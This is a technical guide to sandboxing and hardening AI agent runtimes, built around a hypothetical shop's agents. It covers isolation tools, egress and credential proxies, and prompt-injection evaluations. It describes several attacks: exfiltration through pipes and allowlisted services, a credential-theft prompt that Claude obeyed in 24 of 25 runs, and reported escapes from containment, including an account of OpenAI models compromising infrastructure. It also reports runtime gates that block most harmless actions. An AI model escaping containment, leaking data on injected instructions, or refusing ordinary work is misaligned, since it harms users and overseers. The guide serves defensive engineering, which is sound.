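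The supervisor can also tighten the rules during a run. For example, a package installation needs the network but the tests that follow may not, so the operator can have Sandlock withdraw network access when the test program starts. Sandlock can also keep a command's file changes separate until the operator accepts or discards them, but it can't undo anything the command has sent over the network.

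Sandlock can split a job into stages with different permissions, connected by pipes that carry one stage's output to the next. The analyst's agent could total the orders in one stage and format a report in another:

```python
totals = Sandbox(
    fs_readable=["/usr", "/lib", "/job", "/data/orders"])
report = Sandbox(
    fs_readable=["/usr", "/lib", "/job"])

(totals.cmd(["python3", "/job/totals.py"])
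 | report.cmd(["python3", "/job/report.py"])).run()
```

The first stage can read the orders, and the second receives only what comes through the pipe. Designs such as CaMeL keep untrusted text away from the model that has access to tools, and the kernel could enforce that separation if they used such stages. But Wang and Zheng point out that Sandlock restricts what each stage can do, not what it writes into the pipe. A hostile `totals.py` could write every customer's name and address into the pipe, and the report stage could send them to the attacker if it had network access. The shop should therefore give neither stage network access.

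### What the Sandlock tests show

Wang and Zheng compare Sandlock with four alternatives. These are the main entries, with Docker running in the mode that needs no administrator rights.

| Tool | Start-up time | What restricts system calls | Access to files | Rules for individual web requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | about 6 ms | seccomp | Landlock and held-back changes | yes |
| firejail or bubblewrap | about 30 ms | seccomp | shared directories | no |
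| Firecracker | about 100 ms | not applicable (own kernel) | virtual disk | no |
| gVisor | about 200 ms | user-space kernel | layered file system | no |
| Docker | about 300 ms | default seccomp filter | layered file system and shared directories | no |

If an agent ran 30 commands a minute, each in a new sandbox, start-up would take about 0.2 seconds of every minute with Sandlock and 9 seconds with Docker, a difference a developer would notice. An agent that keeps one sandbox open for a whole session starts it only once, so Sandlock's advantage mostly disappears.

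The Sandlock figure comes from 20 runs of a command that prints a line of text. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the command's running time, and Docker in its ordinary mode took 44 times as long as Sandlock. Wang and Zheng don't report how they obtained the times for Firecracker, gVisor and firejail, so those times are only a rough guide. The comparison also concentrates on features that Sandlock has. It has no row for protection against flaws in the host's kernel, where gVisor and Firecracker would do better.

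The speed tests used Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory. In tests of 100,000 requests, repeated five times, Redis handled 75,200 writes and 74,200 reads a second in Sandlock, compared with 75,500 writes and 73,900 reads without a sandbox. These differences are within the normal variation between runs. In Docker, Redis reached about 76 per cent of its unsandboxed speed, and its slowest responses took roughly three times as long.

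The test used Sandlock's default fixed rules, under which the kernel handles nearly everything. When rules apply to particular servers, each message goes through the supervisor. In a separate test, this raised the round-trip time for a small message from 20 to 55 microseconds, compared with 19 for Docker. The delay would matter for a busy database but not for an agent waiting a second or more for a model's reply.

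Wang and Zheng didn't run Redis in gVisor or Firecracker, and the result would have been a poor guide to performance on most agents' work. A reply in the mailing-list thread *Questions about gVisor's performance* describes Redis as one of gVisor's worst cases, because it does little except send and receive data. Generated code is more likely to resemble the analyst's program, which reads one file and then does calculations.

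Sandlock also passed ten checks that it enforces its rules, such as blocking reads from a forbidden directory. These checks confirm that the rules work in ordinary use, but none involved an attacker trying to defeat the rules.

Sandlock's threat model excludes kernel flaws, side channels and deliberate exhaustion of kernel resources, and it assumes the supervisor and the agent runtime are sound. Wang and Zheng recommend a small virtual machine when hostile customers share a computer. The supervisor deserves particular caution because it is new, and Sandlock's roughly 7,000 lines of Rust have had far less scrutiny than the kernel features underneath. Anthropic reports that across its products the established virtual machines, system-call filters and gVisor held up, while the flaws appeared in components its own engineers had built around them.

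### Approval prompts and Anthropic's figures

Many coding agents started with a different safeguard, asking the user before each risky action. Claude Code originally allowed reading but asked for approval to write files, run commands or use the network. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93 per cent of these requests and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them.

A sandbox lets an agent run commands inside its boundary without asking the user for permission. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code allows the agent to write in the project's directory and denies network access by default. In October 2025 Anthropic reported that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent in its internal use.

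Both figures are Anthropic's measurements of its own product, and neither shows that fewer attacks succeed. The approval rate would be high if most requests were harmless, so the 93 per cent doesn't show how many dangerous ones were approved. The number of prompts would also fall if the sandbox's rules were far too loose. To show a security benefit, Anthropic would have to run the same attacks with and without the sandbox and compare the damage. The case for sandboxing rests on how it works, since the kernel enforces a rule in the same way on every command.

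The user can still undermine the boundary. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce the sandbox for each command, and Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive prompt injection or a click from a tired user can let a command run outside it. The original Cowork design had no component that could grant such an exception.

A sandbox can also start too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in which Claude Code ran code from a project before the user had agreed to trust the project. In one, Claude Code read the project's settings at start-up, and those settings could name a command to run. The fix was to read the settings only after the user accepts. Any runtime that loads configuration from a directory before the user has agreed to trust it can have the same flaw.

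According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode misses about 17 per cent of the actions in which the agent oversteps its task. The company describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, not a replacement for the sandbox.

### Choosing a sandbox

The choice depends on what the code has to run, who else has data on the machine and how long the user can wait.

| Code the agent runs | Who shares the machine | Acceptable start-up delay | Suitable sandbox |
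|---|---|---|---|
| Build tools and tests | one developer | a few milliseconds per command | Landlock and seccomp on Linux, Seatbelt on macOS |
| Calculations and charts, no other programs | one user, in their own browser | the time to load a page | WebAssembly |
| Python with known libraries | staff of one company | a fraction of a second per session | gVisor |
| Any program | customers who don't trust each other | a fraction of a second per session | Firecracker, with one virtual machine per customer |
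| Any program, on the desktop of someone who can't judge commands | one person | a few seconds when the application opens | a full virtual machine |

The table omits ordinary containers because they offer little more protection against hostile code than process restrictions do and start more slowly. They are still a convenient way to package the code's files, and gVisor can run the same container images.

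Operators can reduce the delay by starting a pool of sandboxes before they are needed. *Agent Sandbox*, an add-on for the container management system Kubernetes, can take a sandbox from such a pool. It offers the same programming interface for gVisor and Kata Containers, which runs containers inside small virtual machines, so a team can switch between them without rewriting its agent. The team should destroy each sandbox after use, because code left behind by one customer could otherwise read the next customer's data.

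Combining sandboxes helps most when they don't depend on the same component. Landlock inside a container adds a second set of rules, but a single flaw in the host's kernel can defeat both. Running gVisor inside a virtual machine is stronger, because the attacker has to get past the Sentry, the guest kernel and the virtual machine. gVisor's Systrap platform doesn't need virtualisation hardware, so this combination works on most rented servers.

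The shop could run the analyst's programs in gVisor on a separate server, with a new sandbox for each session. This is suitable because only the shop's own staff use the service, her programs need ordinary Python libraries, and a 200-millisecond wait at the start of a session would not bother her. The sandbox should hold the order export but no passwords or keys. If the shop later offered the same service to outside merchants, each merchant's code would need its own virtual machine.

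## Controlling the files, network traffic and credentials that cross the sandbox boundary

The data analyst's programs run in gVisor on their own server, but she opens the spreadsheets they produce on her office computer. Many spreadsheet programs treat a cell that begins with an equals sign as a formula, so text copied from a customer's complaint can run as a formula outside the sandbox. gVisor does not prevent this even when it works correctly, because it limits only the code that runs inside it.

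An intact sandbox can also fail through the services it may contact, because each one gives the code inside more reach. Two findings from 2026 concern the sandbox boundary. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Pillar Security found trusted programs outside the sandboxes acting on files the agents had written inside them. According to an SC Media column, OpenAI's models escaped containment during an internal security evaluation and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems.

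The analyst's agent doesn't need network access, but a coding agent usually does. Suppose a programmer at the shop uses one on her laptop to maintain the shop's website. It edits the project's files, downloads packages from a public registry and proposes changes on a code-hosting service, so files, requests and credentials frequently cross the sandbox boundary.

### The NVIDIA red team's controls

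*Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's AI Red Team, lists three controls as mandatory for coding agents and recommends six more. Several of these controls concern hooks, commands that a tool runs automatically when certain events occur, such as the user submitting a prompt.

| Control | Level | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Allow network connections only to known-good destinations | required | sending data out; giving an attacker remote access |
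| Block writes outside the workspace | required | planting files that other programs run or obey, such as shell start-up files |
| Block writes to configuration files, wherever they are | required | changing hooks, skills and MCP settings, which often run outside the sandbox |
| Block reads outside the workspace | recommended | exploring the machine and collecting its secrets |
| Sandbox the whole editor and everything it starts | recommended | escapes through hooks and start-up scripts that a command-only sandbox misses |
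| Give the sandbox its own kernel | recommended | attacks on the host's kernel |
| Ask the user every time an action would break the default rules | recommended | reuse of an earlier approval by an attacker |
| Supply only the secrets the current task needs | recommended | misuse of every other credential on the machine |
| Delete or rebuild the sandbox regularly | recommended | a build-up of old code, secrets and company data |

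NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce these rules because an agent runtime can check a command before it starts but can't control the programs that the command launches. The team based its ranking on experience, and the guidance includes no measurements.

The guidance also sets out which rule takes precedence when several apply. A company-wide list of forbidden files comes first, and no user can override it. Next, the agent may read and write anything inside the workspace except configuration. Specific exceptions follow, such as permission to read one key. For anything else, the agent has to ask a person each time.

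Asking the user each time the agent tries to reach a website outside the allowlist works only if requests are rare, because users stop reading frequent prompts. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the documentation for Claude Code's sandbox, describes a looser rule that lets users allow a new website permanently. This reduces prompts, but after one hasty approval, every later attack can use that site. An administrator could instead review recurring requests and add the harmless sites to the allowlist, which also keeps prompts rare.

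Limits on which files an agent can read should probably be required for any agent with network access, because code can't send out a file it can't read. As of May 2026, Claude Code's sandbox let commands read almost the whole computer unless the user narrowed the setting. The sandbox also covered only shell commands and the programs they started. The agent's file-editing tools followed separate permission rules, and when the agent controlled the screen, it used the real desktop. If the sandbox couldn't start, Claude Code showed a warning and ran commands without it, though an administrator could make it refuse to run them.

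### Sorting files by the program that reads them

The risk from a file depends on which outside program will read it and what that program does with it.

| Kind of file | Examples | Outside programs that read it | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | spreadsheets, charts, logs | viewers, spreadsheet programs, other agents | convert it to a simple format and open it as plain values |
| Code | web pages, tests, build scripts | browsers, interpreters, test runners, the build server | a person reviews it, then it runs in a clean environment |
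| Configuration | editor settings, hooks, agent instructions, build-server rules | the editor, Git, the shell, the agent runtime at its next start | the agent may not write it |

Configuration files need the strictest rule because programs often act on them before anyone has looked at them, as Claude Code once did with project settings. NVIDIA therefore doesn't allow an agent to change these files even with the user's approval, and requires the user to edit them directly. A poisoned hook in a shared repository can affect everyone who copies the project.

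File names don't always show which rule applies. In a JavaScript project, `package.json` looks like data because it lists the libraries the project needs, but it can also contain scripts that the package manager runs. The agent may have a good reason to add a library to that file, but the programmer should make the change herself from the agent's suggestion.

A list of protected configuration files is a blocklist, so it can miss files that new development tools introduce. An allowlist of writable directories is stronger. The website agent could write to the directories for pages and tests while the rest of the project stays read-only. Some projects would need rearranging first, because many tools look for their settings in the same directories as the code.

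The programmer also needs a way to inspect the agent's work before it reaches her own copy. Anthropic suggests an overlay file system, which stores the agent's changes in a separate layer that she can apply or discard. She should read the changes as plain text, because opening the agent's copy in her usual editor could activate the settings she wants to check.

Reviewers miss things, so new code should first run in a fresh sandbox without credentials or network access. Teams can easily overlook the build server, which often runs a project's tests automatically when a change arrives and may hold the keys for publishing the website. The shop should withhold those keys while the server tests the agent's changes and provide them only after a person has accepted the code.

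GitHub Agentic Workflows, a service that runs agents on build machines, checks an agent's changes before they take effect. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the agent can read the project on GitHub but can't write to it. If the agent tries to propose a change or post a comment, a separate component stores the request. After the agent finishes, fixed filters discard operations that the workflow's author didn't permit, enforce limits such as three proposed changes per run, and remove secrets and unwanted web addresses. A later job with write permission carries out the remaining operations.

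According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, another agent also searches the stored requests for leaked secrets and malicious code, and can stop the run. This agent has no write access, but it reads text that the attacker may have written, so the attacker can try to hijack it too. The fixed filters are more dependable, although they can't detect a subtle flaw in a permitted change.

A local socket can also provide a path across the sandbox boundary. On Linux, it appears as a file but connects to a running program. If a sandbox includes the socket that controls Docker, code inside can use it to start a container with access to the whole host. An operator should also check every helper that copies files out of the sandbox, since such a helper was the weak point in Semantic Kernel's CVE-2026-25592.

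Files left in a sandbox can cause problems later, so how long the sandbox lasts also matters. NVIDIA's *Where Secure Agent Workspace Fits* describes a design in which a virtual machine can last for weeks, each session gets a new sandbox inside it, and each of the riskiest tool calls gets its own clean environment. A sandbox per session would suit the website agent, because it needs its files for the length of a task.

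### Network rules by address, host name and request path

An egress rule can use only what the component that enforces it is able to read.

| Rule based on | What the component must read | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Address and port | the server's numeric address | many sites can share one address, and a site can move to another |
| Host name | the site name that the program supplies | every function of the site is available, and the name may be misleading |
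| Method and path | the decrypted request | a permitted request can still carry data |

Most web traffic uses TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS. Without decrypting a connection, a proxy (a program that relays traffic) can normally read the host name but not the path or content. Claude Code's built-in proxy filters by host name without decrypting traffic. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to use domain fronting, which means supplying an allowed host name but reaching a different site.

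To apply rules by path, the proxy has to decrypt each request, check it and encrypt it again. Programs in the sandbox must trust the proxy's certificate for this to work. The proxy becomes a sensitive part of the trusted computing base because it can read everything that passes through it, including passwords.

Red Hat (2026) describes finer-grained network rules in OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents. Its proxy denies all connections by default, and the operator can permit them by destination, port, HTTP method, path and the program making the request. The operator could, for example, let the agent runtime reach the model's server without giving a downloaded script the same access. This doesn't stop an attacker who can make the permitted program send the request.

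These rules work only if traffic goes through the proxy. Programs usually find a proxy through a setting, but some ignore it, as the `fetch` function in Node.js does by default. Anthropic addresses this by giving the container no network and connecting it to the proxy through a local socket, so a program that ignores the setting gets no connection.

DNS lookups need to be restricted too, because a program can send data out in the name it looks up. NVIDIA recommends allowing lookups only through designated servers. If those servers forward every query, the data still gets out, so the proxy should look up only the names on its allowlist.

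Even a correct allowlist can let an attacker steal files. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own service to work. An outside researcher reported that hidden instructions in a user's file could make the agent upload other files to that service under an attacker's account. The proxy let the files through because their destination was on the list. Anthropic now calls an allowlist entry a "capability grant", because it gives the agent access to every function that the site offers.

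The repair checks whose account each request uses. A second proxy, inside the virtual machine, decrypts traffic to Anthropic's service and forwards only requests that carry the session's own token. It also blocks headers that could make the service fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic put this proxy in the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. Code that took over the guest kernel could probably bypass the proxy.

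The website agent has two such destinations, a public package registry and a code-hosting service. Both can receive stolen data because anyone can publish a package on the first or create a project on the second. The shop could run its own read-only copy of the registry and let the agent contact only that copy. If the agent then hides customer data in the address of a package request, the data ends up in the shop's logs rather than a stranger's. For the code-hosting service, the proxy can permit only requests for the website's own project. That project must be private, or the agent could publish the data there.

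### Adding credentials outside the sandbox

A security exercise at Anthropic shows why secrets should stay out of the sandbox. In February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to start Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine instructions. The prompt also asked Claude to send the contents of a cloud credentials file to an outside address, and Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. That figure doesn't measure how often injection succeeds in general, because the researcher repeated a single prompt and the request came from the user, whose instructions the model is supposed to follow. An egress rule could have blocked the transfer regardless of the model's output, and a file rule could have prevented Claude from reading the credentials.

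If the agent needs to use an account, a proxy outside the sandbox can hold the key. A request to the code-hosting service would go like this:

1. The agent sends the request to the proxy without a key.
2. The proxy checks the destination, the method and the path against the operator's rules.
3. The proxy adds the key and sends the request over an encrypted connection.
4. The service answers, and the proxy records the exchange and returns the answer to the agent.

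The proxy must decrypt an encrypted request before it can add a key, which requires the same certificate setup as path rules. A custom tool backed by an outside service, like the shop's refund service, avoids this. It takes more programming but lets the shop choose exactly which operations to offer.

The agent never holds the key, so it can't send the key to anyone or use it after the session. It can still misuse the access while it runs. If the key can delete the website's project, the proxy will add the key to a hostile delete request, a flaw known as the confused deputy problem. GitHub gives a related warning that the proxy handling its agents' requests to the model doesn't authenticate code already running in the agent's container. Any program there may therefore be able to make model calls at the account holder's expense.

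The operator should therefore limit both the requests the proxy allows and the permissions of the key. The website agent's key might cover one project, permit proposed changes but no deletions, and expire after an hour. If the proxy lets a bad request through, the code-hosting service still rejects it. The proxy should also block requests to create new keys, because it would otherwise return the new key to the agent.

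A proxy doesn't protect secrets stored in the project's files. Developers often keep passwords in files such as `.env`, and Anthropic notes that even read-only access exposes them. Developers can avoid this by copying into the sandbox only the source files the agent needs.

GitHub chose a more convenient arrangement because coding agents need many of the build machine's compilers and settings. In the version it described in March 2026, the agent could read the machine's whole file system except for selected paths, which GitHub had covered with empty directories. GitHub acknowledges a trade-off between security and usefulness. With this blocklist, a secret in a place nobody thought of would stay readable. GitHub's later documentation describes a safer arrangement that shares only a subset of the system's directories.

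### Red Hat's case for separate sandboxes

The agent runtime and the code it runs don't need to share a sandbox. Red Hat studied more than 20 sandboxing products and argued in May 2026 that the arrangement should depend on the job. On developers' laptops, it recommends putting the whole agent in one sandbox, because the laptop holds credentials that the agent should never have. On platforms that serve many customers, it recommends running the agent loop on the platform and sending tool calls to disposable sandboxes without credentials. Some teams sandbox only the generated code and leave the agent process with full access to their systems. Red Hat considers this a reasonable start but advises teams whose agents work on production systems to move beyond it.

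In July, Red Hat tested a different pairing, with two sandboxes nested around the whole agent. OpenShell, the inner sandbox, controlled files and network traffic, and the outer sandbox was a Kata Containers virtual machine.

The test used three pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs containers. Each pod had the same coding agent, OpenCode, and the same model, Gemma 4 31B. One pod had only the virtual machine, one had only OpenShell, and one had both. The testers ran two attacks on each pod:

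| Attack | Virtual machine only | OpenShell only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the agent's environment variables to an outside listener | succeeded | blocked | blocked |
| Use a kernel flaw to alter a file in another container | blocked | succeeded | blocked |

The testers ran the first attack's command themselves instead of trying to persuade the model to run it, which fits the assumption that the attacker controls the model's output. For the kernel flaw, CVE-2026-31431, they altered a harmless marker file, then started a new container on the same machine to see whether the change appeared there. Red Hat calls this result "host compromised", although the test showed only an altered file in another container.

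Six outcomes illustrate the argument but are too few to measure how much protection the pairing gives. Red Hat, which sells the platform, chose one attack to suit each layer. The pod without OpenShell had no egress filtering, so a simpler network rule might also have stopped the leak. OpenShell's policy allowed traffic only to the model's server, which could not receive stolen files, so the test did not cover the harder problem that Anthropic met with Cowork.

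The nested design also has a weakness that the test couldn't reveal. OpenShell's proxy runs in the same virtual machine as the agent and depends on the same guest kernel. The exploit failed in the virtual machine because of the way Kata supplies files, but a different kernel flaw might let an attacker disable the proxy and send data out. An operator can guard against this by also enforcing the egress rules outside the virtual machine. Anthropic describes such a design, in which the virtual machine has no external network interface and all its traffic goes through a proxy on the host.

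### Links and images in the agent's output

Data can also leak when the interface that displays the agent's answer loads images from URLs the model wrote, as in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. The request comes from the user's browser or chat program, so the sandbox's egress rules don't apply to it. *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Willison, 2024) describes the same problem in chat systems such as Slack, which fetch links to show previews. A program that posts to Slack can turn previews off for its messages.

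A list of trusted sites gives only partial protection. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that many reputable sites have redirects, which can forward a request to an attacker's server. ChatGPT therefore fetches a page or image automatically only if an independent crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found its exact address on the public web. For any other address, ChatGPT looks for a different source or warns the user before opening the link.

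An address that existed before the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. But an attacker could publish several addresses in advance and learn a little from which one the agent fetches. OpenAI claims only to prevent quiet leaks through the address itself, not to ensure that the page is trustworthy.

OpenAI also describes a check for conversation data about to go to a third party. ChatGPT either shows the user the data and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to try another way. Showing the data is better than a general warning because the user can judge it without understanding web addresses.

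The shop can use simpler rules because its customer-service agent rarely needs links. The staff's screen should show the agent's text without loading images or previews. The shop can't control its customers' mail programs, so `reply` should send plain text, and the runtime should remove any web address that isn't on a short list of the shop's own pages.

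## Testing a hardened runtime and counting what an attacker can still do

The shop's runtime now has rules that should hold whatever the model writes, but an ordinary trial can't confirm that they do. If a tester sends the agent a hostile instruction and no refund goes out, either the runtime refused the call or the model never made it. The tester can't tell which, and a new model may behave differently.

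### Replacing the model with a script

The tester replaces the model with a script that writes forbidden tool calls. The runtime receives the script's output where it expects the model's text, so the real parser, dispatcher, tools and limits all run. Only the payment service and the mail server are test copies.

```python
def test_order_outside_the_list(shop):
    script = ScriptedModel([call("refund_order", order=7)])
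    shop.handle(mail_from("ada"), model=script)
    assert shop.payments.sent == []
```

Ada has three orders, so "order 7" refers to nothing and the runtime should refuse it. The last line checks the payment service because that is where the shop would lose money. The agent's closing message is not evidence, because an attacker can put anything in it.

The tester writes a script based on the table of tools and arguments. For each argument, the script tries zero, a negative number, NaN, a huge number and text. It also calls tools that aren't on the list, supplies arguments that the runtime should fill in, such as the customer's identity, and sends two copies of the same refund request at the same time. Nobody can list every bad call, so the tester should also run long sequences of random calls and check that certain rules hold throughout, such as that mail goes only to the sender.

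Red Hat also skipped the model when it tested its nested sandboxes, and two of its practices are worth copying. The testers cleared the host's file cache between runs so that a file altered in one run couldn't affect the next. Each attack also succeeded against at least one configuration, which showed that the attack worked and that, where it failed, the sandbox had stopped it. The shop can get the same assurance by switching off one check at a time and rerunning the test meant to cover it. If the test still passes, it doesn't show that the check works.

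The script must also make permitted calls, because a runtime that refuses everything would pass all the tests so far. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested the language model Gemma-2-9B as a gate that approves or blocks actions. At a setting where the gate missed 1 per cent of the harmful actions, it blocked 78 per cent of the harmless ones. The test used 132 short instructions instead of full tool calls, so the exact figure may not apply to a real runtime, but a shop's agent could not do its job if a gate blocked that many harmless actions.

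Even a less extreme gate can refuse mostly honest work. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026), researchers replaced a scripted planner with a small language model and changed nothing else. The protective layer then refused 2.4 calls per run under attack and 4.6 per ordinary run. The researchers acknowledge that this experiment doesn't establish that the layer caused the safe outcomes, because it had few runs and the planner behaves randomly.

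### Attack-success rates

A scripted test doesn't measure how often a hostile email will lead the model to write a hostile call, so the tester needs a live model for that. *CART* (2026) describes the reverse of a scripted test, in which a real model uses imitation tools that record each call and return a fixed answer. This is a safe way to study any model, but it leaves out the runtime's own checks.

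Researchers usually report the result as an attack-success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. The rate depends heavily on the attacker's effort. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), 13 per cent of attacks on the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded when the attacker could query it 150 times, and 34 per cent succeeded at the largest budget.

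Measured success rates also depend on whether the attacker adapts to the defence. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested a set of defences on the small model Qwen3-4B. The most successful attack on each defence worked, on average, 21.7 per cent of the time when the attack texts were fixed and 41.8 per cent when the attacker revised them after watching the results. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) reports success rates above 90 per cent against most of the twelve defences mentioned earlier, although the majority of the twelve had rates near zero in their original evaluations.

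*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model's instructions. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code, which checked each answer before delivery, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. However, guarding a few known secrets is easier than what most runtime checks have to do.

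Live tests remain useful for comparing models and checking whether the agent still completes its work. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes giving the attacker full knowledge of the policy and reporting four results together: successful attacks, tasks completed compared with an undefended agent, requests for human approval, and delay.

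### One runtime, six models

*Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, March 2026) gives the clearest example of a model's behaviour hiding the effect of the architecture. The researchers ran 47 attack scenarios on OpenClaw with six models. They then repeated the runs with an added layer that checked each tool call against an allowlist and a set of risk patterns, and sent doubtful calls to a person.

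| Model | Attacks blocked, OpenClaw alone | Attacks blocked, with the added layer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3 Max | 68.1% | 72.3% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 48.9% | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.7% | 31.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.0% | 19.1% |

The runtime is the same in every row of the middle column, so the spread from 17 to 83 per cent comes from differences between the models. In these baseline runs, the test environment logged shell commands that reached outside the workspace but didn't block them. Changing one setting from Claude to DeepSeek would remove most of the measured protection.

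In three scenarios, the agent was asked to read a file outside its workspace. The models stopped 17 per cent of these attempts on average, and Claude, the best overall, stopped one of the three. Shan and colleagues explain that the paths looked like ordinary file requests. A kernel rule can block access outside the workspace without relying on a model's guess about whether the request is harmful. For this reason, they recommend containers or virtual machines.

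The results for the added layer are harder to interpret. It stopped eight more attacks with GPT but only one more with DeepSeek, even though 39 attacks had got past DeepSeek and 24 past GPT. Shan and colleagues conclude that models with moderate resistance benefit most. But a runtime check should treat the same call the same way whichever model wrote it. The models may have written different commands, or chance may have played a part, since GPT behaved differently in the two modes on at least one scenario. Testing the layer on one fixed set of calls would have measured its strength independently of the models.

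Most of the scenarios were also direct requests, and only one hid its instruction in a file the agent had to summarise. ClawsBench and the April evaluation of OpenClaw's variants also used live models, so neither measures a runtime separately from the model.

### A perfect score in May 2026

Metere (2026), in *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes*, did take the model out of the main test and reported perfect detection. The paper compares OpenClaw with two hardened versions that Metere develops, one open-source and one proprietary. It concerns four ways in which an agent's actions can differ from its log:

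- Gate bypass: something changed, but the log has no record of it.
- Audit forgery: the log records a change that never happened.
- Silent failure: an action partly took effect, but the log marks it as failed.
- Wrong target: the gate approved one target and the action hit another.

The main test used 1,600 samples, half of them harmless, over the chat services Discord and Telegram. OpenClaw caught none of the attacks, while both hardened versions caught all of them and blocked none of the harmless samples.

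The test set explains much of this result. Only the audit-forgery samples test whether the log matches what happened. In the other three categories, the test sends chat messages containing suspicious text, such as an instruction to ignore earlier orders, a secret key, or an email address next to a phone number. A generator wrote these messages from the same patterns that the gates search for. Metere acknowledges that this measures how well the gates catch what they were designed to catch, not how they handle new attacks. OpenClaw's zero was equally predictable, because the tested command sends messages and has no content filter to refuse them.

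For a broader test, Metere had ten language models write the attacks. The open-source version again caught every attack from the models that produced enough usable samples. But a message counted as an attack only if the gate blocked it or it matched a second, wider set of patterns, so attacks in unfamiliar forms weren't counted. Metere then extended the gate's patterns for leaked secrets, and the gate caught 14.6 per cent more messages. The detection score stayed at 100 per cent despite this improvement, so it is a poor measure of the gate.

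The four categories also leave out most of what the shop fears. Metere excludes data theft that changes nothing, time-of-check to time-of-use faults, colluding operators and side channels. The paper also excludes reworded secrets and hostile text from tools that the gates don't inspect. A fraudulent refund would also pass if the gate approved it and the log recorded it correctly, because the log would match the payment.

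In a larger run, the proprietary version's monitor for unusual behaviour blocked between 85 and 100 per cent of the harmless messages, depending on the category. Metere attributes these false alarms to the speed of the test and expects none at normal rates.

The shop can still compare log and outcome by matching the refund service's log against the payment provider's statement each day. A payment without a log entry means something reached the provider by another route.

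### Scoring sandboxes with the seven-layer taxonomy

The data analyst's agent needs a different test, because it runs whatever code the model writes. The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, which appeared in March 2026, is a scheme for scoring the sandbox around such code. Its primary page is the GitHub repository `kajogo777/the-agent-sandbox-taxonomy`, and its author, georgebuilds, announced it in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*. The scheme divides a sandbox into seven layers: isolation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and logging. Each layer gets one score for strength and another for how finely the operator can adjust it.

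The strength scale is the most useful part. *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, which sets out the scoring rules, defines it as follows.

| Strength | What enforces the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | full access to the network |
| 1 | the program's own cooperation | a proxy that the program may ignore |
| 2 | separate software, which the operator can reconfigure | an ordinary container |
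| 3 | the kernel, with no way to loosen the rule during the session | Landlock or seccomp |
| 4 | hardware, or the absence of the thing under protection | no network device; a key that never enters the sandbox |

Scoring each defense separately shows where a runtime's protection is uneven. georgebuilds gives E2B, a cloud sandbox service, 4 for isolation because it uses Firecracker, but 1 for credentials because the agent can read them in its environment variables. According to the announcement, the most common arrangement combines a strong virtual machine with an open network and raw credentials, which creates a false sense of security.

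TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, written by the head of the software company Coder, notes that the scores for nearly all of the 26 product entries were based on documentation. The project's test program, `ast-probe`, runs inside a sandbox and checks the claims, and a team should trust its results over the published scores. However, the program can't detect monitoring outside the sandbox, may mistake some virtual machines for unprotected processes, and can't score credentials if it finds none.

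Some of the scoring rules are too coarse for a design decision. Landlock and gVisor both score 3 for isolation, although gVisor adds a second kernel that an attacker has to get past. The scheme scores a combination of products by taking the higher score in each layer. That score can be too high when one product depends on another, as OpenShell's proxy depends on the guest kernel in Red Hat's nested design.

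The taxonomy also can't measure the harm permitted actions do. It rates the mechanism that enforces a rule, so a refund limit of 50 euros earns the same score as a limit of 5,000. Human approval earns no score because a person, not the sandbox, makes the decision. TechRadar identifies two further gaps: what happens after containment fails, and how quickly an alert reaches a person. A team can use the seven layers to question a supplier, but it still has to work out how much it could lose.

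### The shop's agent after hardening

The customer-service agent no longer has `run_python`, `run_shell`, `read_file`, `write_file` or `http_get`, and narrowing left it with four tools. Suppose the log of refused calls then shows that the agent regularly needs to do two things the old agent did with Python and files: calculate a partial refund before promising one, and send customers the returns form. The shop adds a narrow tool for each, `compute_refund` and `attach_template`, bringing the total to six.

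| Tool | What the model chooses | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| `search_orders` | price limits | read the sender's own orders |
| `compute_refund` | one of the sender's orders | learn what the shop would repay |
| `refund_order` | one of the sender's orders | trigger a refund, up to the limits |
| `fetch_attachment` | a number in the current message's list | bring more hostile text into the prompt |
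| `attach_template` | one of a few fixed documents | send the wrong form |
| `reply` | the text | make false statements to the sender in the shop's name |

Order searches still cover only the sender's account, and replies go only to that account's registered address. The runtime must ignore any other reply address in the message, or an attacker could redirect the answer.

No tool in the table gives an attacker a general interpreter or a free choice of file, recipient or web address. Of the remaining tools, `refund_order` could lose the shop the most money, and the shop can calculate the maximum loss.

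### Bounding the loss

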